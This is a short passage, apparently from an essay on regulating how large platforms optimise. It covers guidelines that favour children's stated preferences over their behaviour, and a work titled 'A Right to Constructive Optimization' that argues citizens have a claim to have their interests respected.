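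The guidelines therefore put children's stated preferences ahead of their behaviour and require a welfare test before a platform may learn from that behaviour. *A Right to Constructive Optimization* would extend some protection to everyone. It argues that people, as citizens as well as consumers, have a legitimate claim that very large platforms respect their interests when deciding what to optimise.
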